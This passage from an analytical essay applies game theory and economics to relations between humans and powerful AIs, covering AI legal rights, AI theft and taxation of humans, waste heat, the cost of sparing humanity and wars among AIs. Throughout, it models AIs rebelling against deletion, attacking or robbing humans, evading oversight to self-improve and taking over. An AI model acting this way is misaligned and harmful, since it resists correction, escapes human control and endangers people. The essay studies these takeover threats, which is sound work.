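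Salib and Goldstein explain why some obvious remedies would fail. Threats of punishment don't deter an AI that already expects to be deleted. If humans and AIs signed a peace treaty, no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Humans could also promise not to delete AIs while still making them work. In one version of the game, this gives an obedient AI a payoff of 1,500 and leaves humans with 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys. But if a lone attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans can't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. AIs would also doubt that humans would keep a promise that requires them to give up so much.

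### One war or thousands of trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without an enforceable contract, this deal is a small version of the same dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both keep their word, but a cheat gets 5 and leaves an honest partner with nothing. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep the deal. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue protects it from people who threaten to smash its computers.

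An AI gains more from peace than from war if it expects to trade with humans at least 1,667 times. It can win a war against them only once, for a gain of 5,000. Each trade is worth 3, so 1,667 trades are worth 5,001.

This sum treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would, in general, simply mean that more trades were needed. That is true only for a very patient AI. A discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much an agent values a gain one period from now compared with the same gain today. An endless series of trades is worth

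3/(1 − δ),

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough. If the two sides trade once a year, the AI must care almost as much about next year as about this one. If they trade every day, it is enough for the AI to value gains a year away at about 80 per cent of gains today. Frequent trade therefore protects humans much better than rare trade.

The risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. Suppose an AI doesn't mind waiting but thinks that each trade has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last. It can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in all, so it should attack. In a world of many powerful AIs, trade might end because another AI robbed the humans first. Salib and Goldstein leave this out because they treat all AIs as one player.

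A foreseeable end to trade is worse still. Salib said on the AXRP podcast that if both sides could foresee that trade would soon stop benefiting them, they would probably expect war at that point and so start it now. He agreed with the host, Daniel Filan, that both sides need to believe that trade might go on indefinitely.

Even if trade is worth more than war, each side might attack because it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will chase hares if they don't trust each other. If endless trade is worth 10,000 to an AI, it should attack only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is above 83 per cent. If trade is worth 5,500, that threshold falls to 33 per cent.

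*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also treats cooperation between humans and AIs as a stag hunt and argues that current AI development lacks the conditions for it. Developers can't read an AI's goals, AIs have no reason to believe that humans care about their welfare, and AIs have no remedy against humans who cheat. The right to sue would give AIs a remedy but would do little about the other two problems.

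Salib and Goldstein's best reply is that humans should grant these rights early, while humans can still control AIs. Humans could otherwise keep everything the AIs produced, so giving some of it up would make their good intentions easier to believe. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that AIs would want secure legal rights as protection against one another, which would give them a reason to defend the system even if they did not care about humans.

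### What the rights can't do

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal would not restrain an AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trading with them. They accept, as Noah Smith does, that an AI short of energy might do better to let humans starve. Trade in things humans already own, such as land or computers, stops once each belongs to whoever values it most. After that, peace depends on whether AIs still find human work worth buying.

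Rights could also make a war worse by postponing it. An AI with only an even chance of winning now might trade peacefully for years, grow rich and then attack once it was sure to win. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and would not give them a right to copy themselves freely. Humans may be unable to enforce such rules for long, but in a world of many powerful AIs, other AIs would have their own reasons to stop a rival from becoming too strong.

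Humans could keep some resources even if they couldn't win a war. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer an even split. If AIs had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 5 per cent, they could expect about 94 per cent. They would still do better to let humans keep up to about 6 per cent than to fight for it. Salib and Goldstein suggest widening this margin with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. That would hurt AIs much more than humans, as long as AIs could not disable the system first.

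Salib gave AXRP the example of Guatemala. The United States could seize its natural resources without serious military resistance, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. The United States has shown less restraint in Guatemala's politics. In 1954 the CIA organised a coup that overthrew the elected government, which had taken unused land from the American-owned United Fruit Company.

### What a thief loses by taking everything

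In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, studies an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. The paper starts with humans in a strong position and then removes their protections.

At first, human governments can still punish theft. The AI buys its zinc instead of stealing it if it expects punishment, and it expects punishment only if punishing the theft costs humans less than tolerating it. Humans would not spend 200 to punish a theft that cost them 50. This assumption is probably too pessimistic about small thefts, because governments often punish them at a loss to deter future thieves.

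Thompson then supposes that AIs are too strong for humans to punish, but that each controls only its own area. An AI can take everything from the humans there or skim off a part. If it takes everything, some of them move to a rival's area for good, with their ability to produce zinc. Let *S* be the gain from taking everything now, *T* the yearly gain from skimming, and *s* the yearly gain after a robbery. Skimming is at least as good for the AI if

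*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values skimming at 400 and robbery at 190, so it skims. With a discount factor of 0.5, it values skimming at 80 and robbery at 110, so it robs.

Holding back works like an investment. The AI gives up 60 now (100 minus 40) and gains 30 in every later year (40 minus 10). That is a return of 50 per cent a year, so the AI should rob the humans only if it can earn more than that elsewhere.

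Thompson expects AIs to be patient because an AI with backups has no natural lifespan. But an immortal AI could have better investments than sparing humans. If AI-run factories returned 100 per cent a year, it would do better to take the extra 60 and build factories. If they returned 30 per cent, it would hold back, given these numbers. But if it could skim only 20 a year, sparing the humans would return only 12.5 per cent, and it would do better to rob them. Very fast industrial growth could therefore be dangerous for humans even if AIs live for ever.

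A patient AI could also behave like an impatient one if it risked losing its area to a rival. With the original numbers, an AI that cared equally about every year would still rob the humans if that risk were more than one in three each year.

Even a patient AI doesn't pay for the zinc in this case, because skimming is always more profitable. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by taking less.

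### Could humans run away?

Fleeing one AI protects humans only if a rival AI lets them in and treats them better. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc, is kinder or is better at stealing, but doesn't show that such a rival would exist.

States have usually welcomed refugees they had a use for. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled. Brandenburg wanted skilled workers, so it offered the refugees tax exemptions and building materials. In July 1938, 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss refugees from Nazi Germany, most of them Jews. Many of these refugees had skills too, but unemployment was high, antisemitism was common and Germany let them take very little money out. Almost none of the countries agreed to take more.

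Refugees also can't take everything with them. The cellist in Lisbon could take her cello, but the woman with the solar field would have to leave the field behind, and the AI she fled could keep it. If AIs mainly want land or minerals, they lose little when the owners leave.

Several AIs might operate in the same city rather than in separate areas, and each could rob the same people. Moving would not help those people much, and if one AI left them something, another might take it.

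AIs could also agree to return runaways without merging into a singleton. In the early seventeenth century, large Russian landowners lured peasants away from smaller estates, whose owners petitioned the tsar to stop it. The law code of 1649 abolished the time limit for recovering runaways and bound peasants and their descendants to the land, and serfdom lasted until 1861.

The Russian landowners had a tsar to enforce the rule. A multipolar order would have no such authority, and an AI that needed workers might secretly keep the runaways it had promised to return. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs could collude for long while humans were valuable. If humans weren't valuable, AIs would have no need to collude, because no AI would want to take in runaways.

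### One master

If humans can't leave, because AIs collude or because one AI is far stronger than its rivals, Thompson expects the AI to tax them. People who have lost everything produce less, so a patient AI takes a share each year and leaves them enough to keep working. The economist Mancur Olson used the same reasoning to explain why a bandit who settles and rules a place takes less than one passing through. The condition for restraint is the same as before, except that *s* is now small because the humans are ruined, not because they have left. The AI might even commit to a fixed tax so that humans would invest more.

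A group of colluding AIs would hold back less reliably than a single AI master. Each would gain by taking more while the others held back. Unless the AIs could divide the tax and punish members that took too much, each might take as much as it could from humans, like a bandit passing through.

Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and argues that a patient AI would give enslaved humans food, healthcare and education if this made them more productive over time. Human slave-owners behaved worse than this suggests. Planters in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, bought close to 800,000 Africans over roughly a century, but only about half a million enslaved people were living there in 1789. Many planters found it cheaper to buy new captives than to treat people well enough for them to survive and raise children, so even a patient owner had little financial reason to treat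 them well.

### Payment in advance

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything from humans, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no future income to protect, so if humans produce a lot of zinc, it will take all of it. Humans therefore produce only enough for themselves. That leaves so little to steal that the AI is better off ignoring them or paying them in advance to produce more.

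Let *E* be the value to the AI of the zinc it would buy, after subtracting the price, and *I* the value of ignoring humans and doing something else. Because the zinc comes later, the AI multiplies *E* by a discount factor, β. It pays in advance if

β ≥ *I*/*E*.

If *E* is 20 and *I* is 15, β has to be at least 0.75. Otherwise the AI ignores the humans, who live at subsistence level. Humans can do better here than under a patient master, because the AI has to pay them.

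The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on precolonial west central Africa, where some travelling traders were strong enough to rob the villages they traded with. Villagers kept little worth stealing, so traders often gave them goods on credit and collected ivory, rubber or wax later.

But the strong can also force people to produce. In the 1890s, agents of the Congo Free State, King Leopold II of Belgium's private colony, took village women hostage until the men gathered a quota of wild rubber. The villagers' power to withhold future work didn't protect them, because the agents could make refusal worse than working. In Thompson's advance-payment game, humans can refuse safely because the AI can't use this kind of force. The game also gives the AI no reason to take their land, which exists whether they work or not.

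### What if the AI can use the land itself?

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans can't punish the AI, humans can't leave, and the AI is impatient. This conclusion assumes that a robbery reduces the AI's income in later years. The AI might instead put its own machines on the land and earn more than before.

The following extension of the model is the writer's own. Suppose that after the robbery the AI uses the land and materials itself and earns *v* a year, after its costs, instead of *s*. Restraint then requires

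*T* ≥ (1 − δ)*S* + δ*v*.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of *S* and *v*. Since *S* is larger than *T*, the average is also larger than *T* whenever *v* is at least as large as *T*, and the AI then robs the humans however patient it is. The table again uses *S* = 100 and *T* = 40.

| What the AI could earn from the land each year (*v*) | Lowest discount factor at which it holds back | Yearly return on holding back |
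|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 30 | 0.86 | 17% |
| 39 | 0.98 | 1.7% |
| 40 or more | none | none |

Patience therefore protects humans only while their output, minus what they need to live, exceeds what the AI could make from the same resources. If the people on a piece of land produce 70 units a year and need 30 to live, the AI can take at most 40. An AI that could earn 45 from the land would rob them, even though they produce 70.

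Humans' threat to leave would also stop working, since the AI would be glad to see them go. Something like this happened in the Scottish Highlands. Around 1800 many landlords needed tenants to gather and burn kelp, a seaweed whose ash was used to make soap and glass, so they supported an 1803 law that made the voyage to America more expensive. After the Napoleonic Wars kelp prices collapsed. The landlords were no less patient than before, but sheep were now worth more to them than tenants on much of the land. Between 1848 and 1851 one landowner, John Gordon of Cluny, shipped almost 3,000 people from his islands to Canada, some of them by force.

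Thompson argues that AIs will still value human output because of humans' comparative advantage. That depends on human work being worth more to an AI than the land and energy that keep humans alive, which is doubtful in the long run. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, and suggests that humans could pay it to do less harm. The greater the harm, the more they would want to pay. But they might still have nothing the AI wants, and an AI that could take the payment would have no reason to earn it.

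A better defence of Thompson's conclusion is that *v* might stay low for a long time. An AI with a limited number of machines can only use them on human land by moving them from somewhere else. If they would earn 45 a year in a village and 40 in an empty desert, clearing the village gains the AI only 5 a year, so *v* is 5. On the numbers in the table, a patient AI would leave the village alone and tax it. Once the AI has enough machines to fill the desert as well, clearing the village gains it the full 45, and even a patient AI would do so.

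## Could AIs simply leave humans alone, and what would it cost them?

Suppose the AIs have filled the desert with machines, and none of them buys human work or enforces a human's claim to anything. Humans might still hope to be ignored, since Earth is tiny compared with the space around it and AIs would have no particular interest in a fishing village, but AIs could kill the villagers as a side effect of what they do elsewhere.

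### Dying without an enemy

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by whether states, institutions, individuals, AIs or nobody intended it. In its story of unintended extinction, robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work, and come to outnumber humans as customers and voters. In one region after another, farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops. Some places also fill up with pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines. Most people starve within a few years after farming ends.

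Even in this story, humans protest and the machines deliberately kill the violent ones "as pests". That seems realistic, because billions of starving people would resist. An AI that had no wish to harm anyone might gain a reason to do so once people began sabotaging its power stations.

Humans have done similar things to one another. From about 1960, Soviet planners diverted the two rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. They expected the sea to shrink and thought cotton was worth more than fish. By the early 1980s the commercial catch had fallen from around 40,000 tonnes a year to nothing, and the wind was blowing salt and pesticides from the dry seabed over nearby towns. The government brought in frozen fish from distant oceans to keep the canneries open. This cost little compared with the value of the cotton, but the government did it only because it had some reason to look after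 the cannery workers.

AIs could also starve humans without disturbing any farmland. Roughly half of the world's people eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, and factories make most of that fertiliser from natural gas. If AIs burned the gas in power stations instead, harvests would collapse.

Changes to the air could be worse because nobody can move away from them. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere because certain bacteria gave it off as waste. It was poisonous to many microbes and probably killed a large share of them. Descendants of the survivors still live in places without oxygen, such as deep mud and animal guts.

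### How much heat can Earth take?

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates about as much back into space. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. So people use about one six-thousandth as much energy as Earth absorbs.

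This sounds like a comfortable margin, but repeated doubling would use it up quickly. The number of doublings before energy use reaches 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight is

log₂(0.01 × 1.2 × 10¹⁷ / 2 × 10¹³) = log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9,

and the number before it equals absorbed sunlight is log₂ 6,000, or about 12.6.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) studies how this kind of growth would affect Earth-like planets. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero, so to shed 1 per cent more heat, it must warm by about a quarter of 1 per cent. Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 degrees above absolute zero, so it would warm by about 0.7 °C.

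The real figure would be higher because warming causes further warming. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds 3.93 watts of heating per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. One per cent of absorbed sunlight is about 2.4 watts per square metre. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, that much would eventually warm the planet by about 1.8 °C.

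For comparison, IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* puts the heating from all human activity so far at 3.10 watts per square metre, and the resulting warming at 1.37 °C by 2025. The oceans are still warming in response, so temperatures would keep rising even if the heating stopped increasing. Waste heat at the 1 per cent level would add heating equal to about three-quarters of that 3.10 watts. Many people would suffer and some would die, but humanity would survive.

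Without shelter, humanity would not survive many more doublings. The table leaves out feedbacks, so it understates the warming. The slowest growth rate is the rate at which the world's energy supply grew in 2025.

| Energy use compared with absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Years at 1.7% growth | Years at 15% | Years at 30% | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 | 243 | 29 | 16 | 0.7 °C |
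| 10% | 9.2 | 379 | 46 | 24 | 7 °C |
| 100% | 12.6 | 516 | 62 | 33 | 54 °C |

In the bottom row, Earth's average temperature would be about 70 °C. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, it would take about 17 years for the climate to go from one humans could live with to one that would kill anyone who went outside.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that if the world's energy use grew 15 per cent a year, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They take the 15 per cent from the recent growth of data centres but apply it to all the energy the world uses. Data centres used 788 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Energy Institute, *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs*, 2026), less than half a per cent of the world's energy. Starting from that amount, 15 per cent growth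 would take about 100 years to reach the same limit. But AIs that could build their own factories and power stations might increase their energy use much faster than 15 per cent a year.

All this assumes that the energy comes from a source such as nuclear fusion, which releases heat that Earth would not otherwise have received. Solar panels on the ground heat the planet much less, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land. At 10 watts per square metre, panels on all the world's cropland would supply only eight times as much energy as people use today. Reaching the 1 per cent level would mean covering about 80 per cent of all land. AIs would presumably start with the deserts, but after their energy use had doubled a few times they would want the fields too. AIs that relied on solar power would therefore threaten humans with hunger long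 before the planet overheated.

AIs have their own reasons to keep Earth cool, since machines work better when they can get rid of heat easily. But many computer chips can run at 70 °C or more. AIs might eventually stop heating the planet out of self-interest, though perhaps not until most humans were dead.

They could also move into space. Nachtrieb and Smith note that SpaceX has applied for permission to put AI data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant and waste heat doesn't warm the Earth. (Smith works for Blue Origin, another rocket company.) But nearly all the mines, factories and launch sites are on Earth, so AIs would have to build up industry here before they could build much in space, and they might do most of the damage in those years.

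### What would it cost to spare humans?

Some people who want faster AI development say that the solar system is so large that AIs would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines AIs building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and catches all its light. Earth would go dark unless they left a gap. If *R* is Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, the gap would cost them a share of the Sun's output equal to

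π*R*²/(4π*d*²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that this alone wouldn't lead him to send it to you.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, also thinks AIs would give up very little by sparing humans. He guesses that killing humans could increase AIs' resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He thinks delay matters more than the Dyson sphere. AIs that built industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and avoiding that might delay them by closer to a month than a year.

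Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping humans alive might involve putting them in shelters while the oceans boiled. To preserve Earth itself, AIs would have to give up more, but probably still less than a billionth.

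AIs would lose so little from a month's delay because they would have billions of years to use what they reached. The universe is expanding, so each year some distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. The loss is roughly one part in five billion a year, or one in 60 billion a month. The next table converts these losses into shares of Arnault's fortune. The shares are not strictly comparable, since some started as shares of the Sun's output and others as shares of everything AIs could ever reach.

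| What AIs give up | Share | Equivalent for Arnault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 watts for each of eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
| Christiano's lower figure | 10⁻¹² | 17 cents |
| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | $3 |
| Sunlight for Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Christiano's higher figure | 10⁻⁹ | $170 |

The first row is the bare minimum, the power needed to grow food for eight billion people in shelters. Crops grown under lamps turn perhaps 1 per cent of the electricity into food, so this would take about 8 × 10¹³ watts, four times what the world uses now. By the time AIs used as much energy as 10 per cent of absorbed sunlight, feeding people would take less than 1 per cent of their supply, and in the long run almost none of it.

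How much AIs lose by sparing humans depends heavily on when the loss comes and how much they care about the present. A patient AI without rivals can measure the loss as a share of everything it will ever own. The patient AI from the zinc example has a discount factor of 0.9 a year, so a month's delay lowers the value of its whole future by about 0.9 per cent. For Arnault, the equivalent loss would be $1.5 billion instead of $3.

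### Who would want to pay?

An AI that doesn't care about humans at all would not give up even the equivalent of 0.04 cents for them. If a gap in the Dyson sphere leaves it slightly worse off and brings it nothing it wants, it will close the gap. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Arnault, who could spend $77 on a particular biscuit but would do so only if he wanted to.

Several readers objected to the comparison. One pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so somebody who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky had said he was denying only that Arnault pays for goals that aren't his own, not that he does good. At $77 each, Arnault could buy about 2.2 billion things before he ran out of money, and there are far more things than that for sale. Another reader replied that humans would only be asking to keep what they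 already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. That is true of people, who usually feel worse about taking something than about not giving it, but an AI might not see any difference.

Leaving humans alone would take so few resources that a very weak preference for doing so might be enough. Christiano thinks it quite likely that AIs would have such a preference. A trillionth of world income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting the environment, on the welfare of strangers, and on honouring gods that most people don't believe in. He expects AIs to have messy preferences too, and humans would be prominent in their training and early history.

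Nate Soares doubts that a weak preference about humans would save anyone. He expects that an AI with such a preference would find something it liked better than the humans who happen to exist. It might replace them with creatures that are easier to please, much as people who like wolves have mostly ended up with dogs.

Preferring that humans live is also different from being willing to give up a fixed share of one's resources for it. If peaches and apples cost the same, it makes sense for someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents to buy only peaches, not to spend 1 per cent of the grocery money on apples. Similarly, a month's delay might lose AIs about a third of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars, and an AI that mildly preferred a world with humans might still prefer the stars. Greenblatt replies that he has in mind an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources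 however much that bought, just as most people wouldn't wipe out an alien species to gain one more galaxy. He and his critics mainly disagree about whether AIs would have this kind of concern.

An AI that doesn't care about humans might still keep them alive as part of a trade. Greenblatt suggests that AIs spreading through space could meet aliens who care what happened to humanity and would offer something in return for its survival. He also takes seriously acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. This is speculative, and such a trading partner might be satisfied with scanned human brains kept in storage.

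### Half of humanity, or all or none?

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50 per cent of people will die on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power by acting against their developers' intentions. This doesn't require one AI to defeat the others, so a multipolar order could begin with such a takeover. But he excludes cases in which AIs gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. His estimate therefore doesn't cover the kind of gradual, lawful change Assadi hopes for.

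The estimate combines three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want to kill humans or drastically alter them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

For industry, Greenblatt starts by assuming that everyone would die if AIs had no motive to prevent it. He gives an 85 per cent chance that they have at least a small motive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough. Together, these give roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then lowers the risk slightly, mainly because AIs might care about humans a good deal.

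The result depends largely on the 85 per cent chance that AIs would care even a little. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent instead lowers the chance that a small motive exists and works from about 70 per cent to 12. Nobody has good evidence for either number. Current AI models often express concern for people, but companies train them to, and that training would by definition have at least partly failed in a misaligned AI that had taken over.

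Another critic thinks that Greenblatt has the shape of the risk wrong, and expects either very few deaths or extinction. This critic gives a 63 per cent chance that advanced AI kills less than 1 per cent of people. There is a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a small remnant, kept as if in a zoo, and just 8 per cent for anything in between. (These figures include the possibility that AIs never take over. If they do, the critic expects about 89 per cent of people to die.)

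The critic argues that humans who saw the oceans warming would fight back, and would either win or give the AIs a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies also tend to limit the damage until something overwhelms them, and then deaths rise very quickly. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

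The heat calculation partly supports this view. Energy use takes fewer than seven doublings to go from 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight to 100 per cent, so fast industrial growth on Earth, unless stopped, would soon kill everyone outside a shelter. The argument about humans fighting back is weaker in a stable order that has lasted for decades. By then humans might have no weapons that could seriously threaten AIs, and AIs could ignore humans or protect a few of them without much risk.

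### What changes with several AIs?

A company without serious competitors can afford to be generous because it has spare resources, which economists call slack. A shop that makes a profit of 1 per cent can't give 2 per cent of its sales to charity for long, however kind its owner is. An AI that ruled alone would have an enormous amount of slack, and would lose one part in 60 billion by pausing for a month to save humanity.

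An AI with rivals could lose much more. Suppose that two equal AIs are growing at the same rate, and one of them pauses for a month to move people into shelters while the other keeps going. If *g* is the number of times an AI doubles in size each month, the one that paused ends up with a share of

1/(1 + 2^*g*)

of what the two own. If they double once a year, this is 48.6 per cent, so the pause costs it 1.4 per cent of everything. If they double every month, it is left with a third. If they double every week, it is left with less than 5 per cent.

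The two AIs together lose almost nothing in the long run if one pauses, but the one that pauses loses between about one part in 60 and one half, rather than one part in 60 billion. Christiano considers conflict among AIs the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover. To win, the AIs may need to build quickly or seize resources from humans, even if all of them would slightly prefer humans to live. Greenblatt also lists an industrial race among AIs that can't coordinate as a case in which a slight preference for human survival wouldn't be enough to save us.

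Unambitious AIs wouldn't solve this problem. Some might be content with a few gigawatts each and never build a Dyson sphere. But Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep building more ambitious AIs because those make more money, and that a lazy AI might itself build a hard-working one to do its work. A single AI that wants all the sunlight is enough to put Earth in the dark, unless the others stop it.

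A stable order would soften the competition somewhat, because an AI that fell behind would lose wealth but might survive. An AI left with a third of the solar system could still do most of what it wanted. Falling behind would be much more dangerous if the larger AI could then rob it.

An AI that cared about humans could also compensate its rivals for pausing at the same time. Suppose there are ten equal AIs and only one cares. If all ten pause for a month, the other nine together lose about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of all future resources. The one that cares could make up their loss with less than a billionth of its wealth. It might have to give more in practice, since each of the nine could refuse to stop until it received a larger share, and impatient AIs would want far more. The nine would also need to be able to check that none of them was still building.

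Britain did something like this in the nineteenth century. After banning its own slave trade in 1807, it paid Spain £400,000 under a treaty of 1817 to restrict and then end the Spanish trade. Its navy patrolled the coast of West Africa, seizing some 1,600 ships and freeing around 150,000 people over about 50 years. The captives had nothing to offer in return and no power over British policy. But Britain had by far the strongest navy in the world, an advantage no member of a multipolar order could count on, and slave ships still carried well over two million people across the Atlantic after 1807.

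Countries have sometimes managed to protect the air they share. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, with trade restrictions for countries that stayed out and, from 1990, a fund to help poorer ones comply. But people in all of those countries were at risk of skin cancer, and AIs would have much less to fear from bad air. Even people who will suffer from climate change have not agreed to stop causing it. IGCC reports that greenhouse gas emissions reached a record in 2024.

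The number of AIs therefore affects humans differently depending on whether they live in the open air or in shelters. People can survive in the open air only if nearly all AIs limit their heat and pollution. One AI is enough to keep some people alive in shelters, as long as the others leave the shelters alone. Suppose there are 20 AIs and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of caring enough to build shelters. The chance that at least one does so is 88 per cent. If each also has an independent 90 per cent chance of limiting its own heat and pollution, the chance that all 20 do so is only 12 per cent. AIs trained on similar data would probably have similar attitudes to humans, which would bring these figures closer to the 10 and 90 per cent for a single AI.

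If only one AI protected humans, the number it saved would depend on its size and on how far it could safely fall behind its rivals. When AIs together use energy equal to 10 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, an AI with a twentieth of that energy has 6 × 10¹⁴ watts. Growing food under lamps for eight billion people would take about 13 per cent of its power, which might be too much for an AI in a close race. Feeding 100 million that way would take less than 0.2 per cent. An AI that cared a little about humans might therefore save the species but let most people die.

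## Would AIs in a stable order still fight one another?

How far an AI can safely fall behind depends on whether its rivals would attack it. Even if no AI can take over, AIs might go to war over something smaller. Such a war is hard to explain because it would destroy things that both sides want.

Suppose two AIs, North and South, both claim a band of orbit near the Sun that will yield 100 units of energy. If they fight, North has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the war will destroy a fifth of the orbit's value. North can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units from war, and South can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. Any deal that gives North between 48 and 68 units, and South the rest, is therefore better for both than fighting.

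More generally, if *p* is North's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys, North's share in such a deal lies between

*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

The gap between these two numbers is always *d*, so a deal exists whenever war destroys anything at all.

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational states go to war. Two are hidden information and the commitment problem, which Assadi also names as obstacles to agreement. The third is that both sides may want something they can't divide. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this reasoning to humans and AIs of roughly equal power. He sets aside AIs that are far stronger, since they could win with hardly any losses. The reasoning may therefore suit wars between AI powers, which would be more evenly matched.

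### Would they agree on who would win?

North and South can fail to reach a deal if both are too optimistic. Suppose North puts its chance of winning at 75 per cent, while South puts North's chance at 40 per cent. North then expects 60 units from war and South expects 48. These add up to 108, but there are only 100 units to divide, so no deal can satisfy both. This happens whenever North's estimate of its own chance exceeds South's estimate of it by more than *d*/(1 − *d*).

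| Share of the prize that war destroys | Gap in estimates that rules out a deal |
|---|---|
| 2% | more than 2 percentage points |
| 5% | more than 5.3 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 50% or more | none |

Wars are easiest to start by mistake when the sides would lose little by fighting. This is a reason to worry about AIs, because an AI with backups would survive the loss of its machines, and automated factories might soon replace the machines.

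North and South can't always avoid the mistake by showing each other their weapons. If North has found a flaw in South's software, it can't prove this without helping South to fix the flaw. Openness can also be dangerous when there are several rivals. Before the American invasion of 2003, Saddam Hussein left some doubt about whether Iraq had banned weapons, partly because he wanted Iran to fear them. An AI that proved to one rival that it was harmless might also show another that it was easy to attack.

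Goldstein gives further reasons to expect misjudgements. AI abilities are hard to measure, test scores don't show how likely an AI is to win a war, and nobody has fought this kind of war before. These problems would affect AIs too, at least in their first wars. He also expects humans to underestimate AIs and to analyse evidence differently from them, but AIs trained in similar ways might analyse evidence alike. They could also check their estimates by simulating the same war thousands of times. AIs would probably agree about the odds more often than governments do, except where hidden weapons mattered a lot.

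### Would they keep a deal?

Fast growth makes promises harder to trust. Suppose the orbit yields 10 units a year for ten years, and South is growing so fast that North's chance of winning will fall from 60 per cent now to 20 per cent next year. North can still expect 48 units from fighting today. If it waits, it can get at most 10 units in the first year. After that, South could expect 0.8 × 72 = 57.6 units from fighting over the remaining 90, so it would leave North no more than 32.4. Waiting therefore gets North at most 10 + 32.4 = 42.4 units, so it attacks now.

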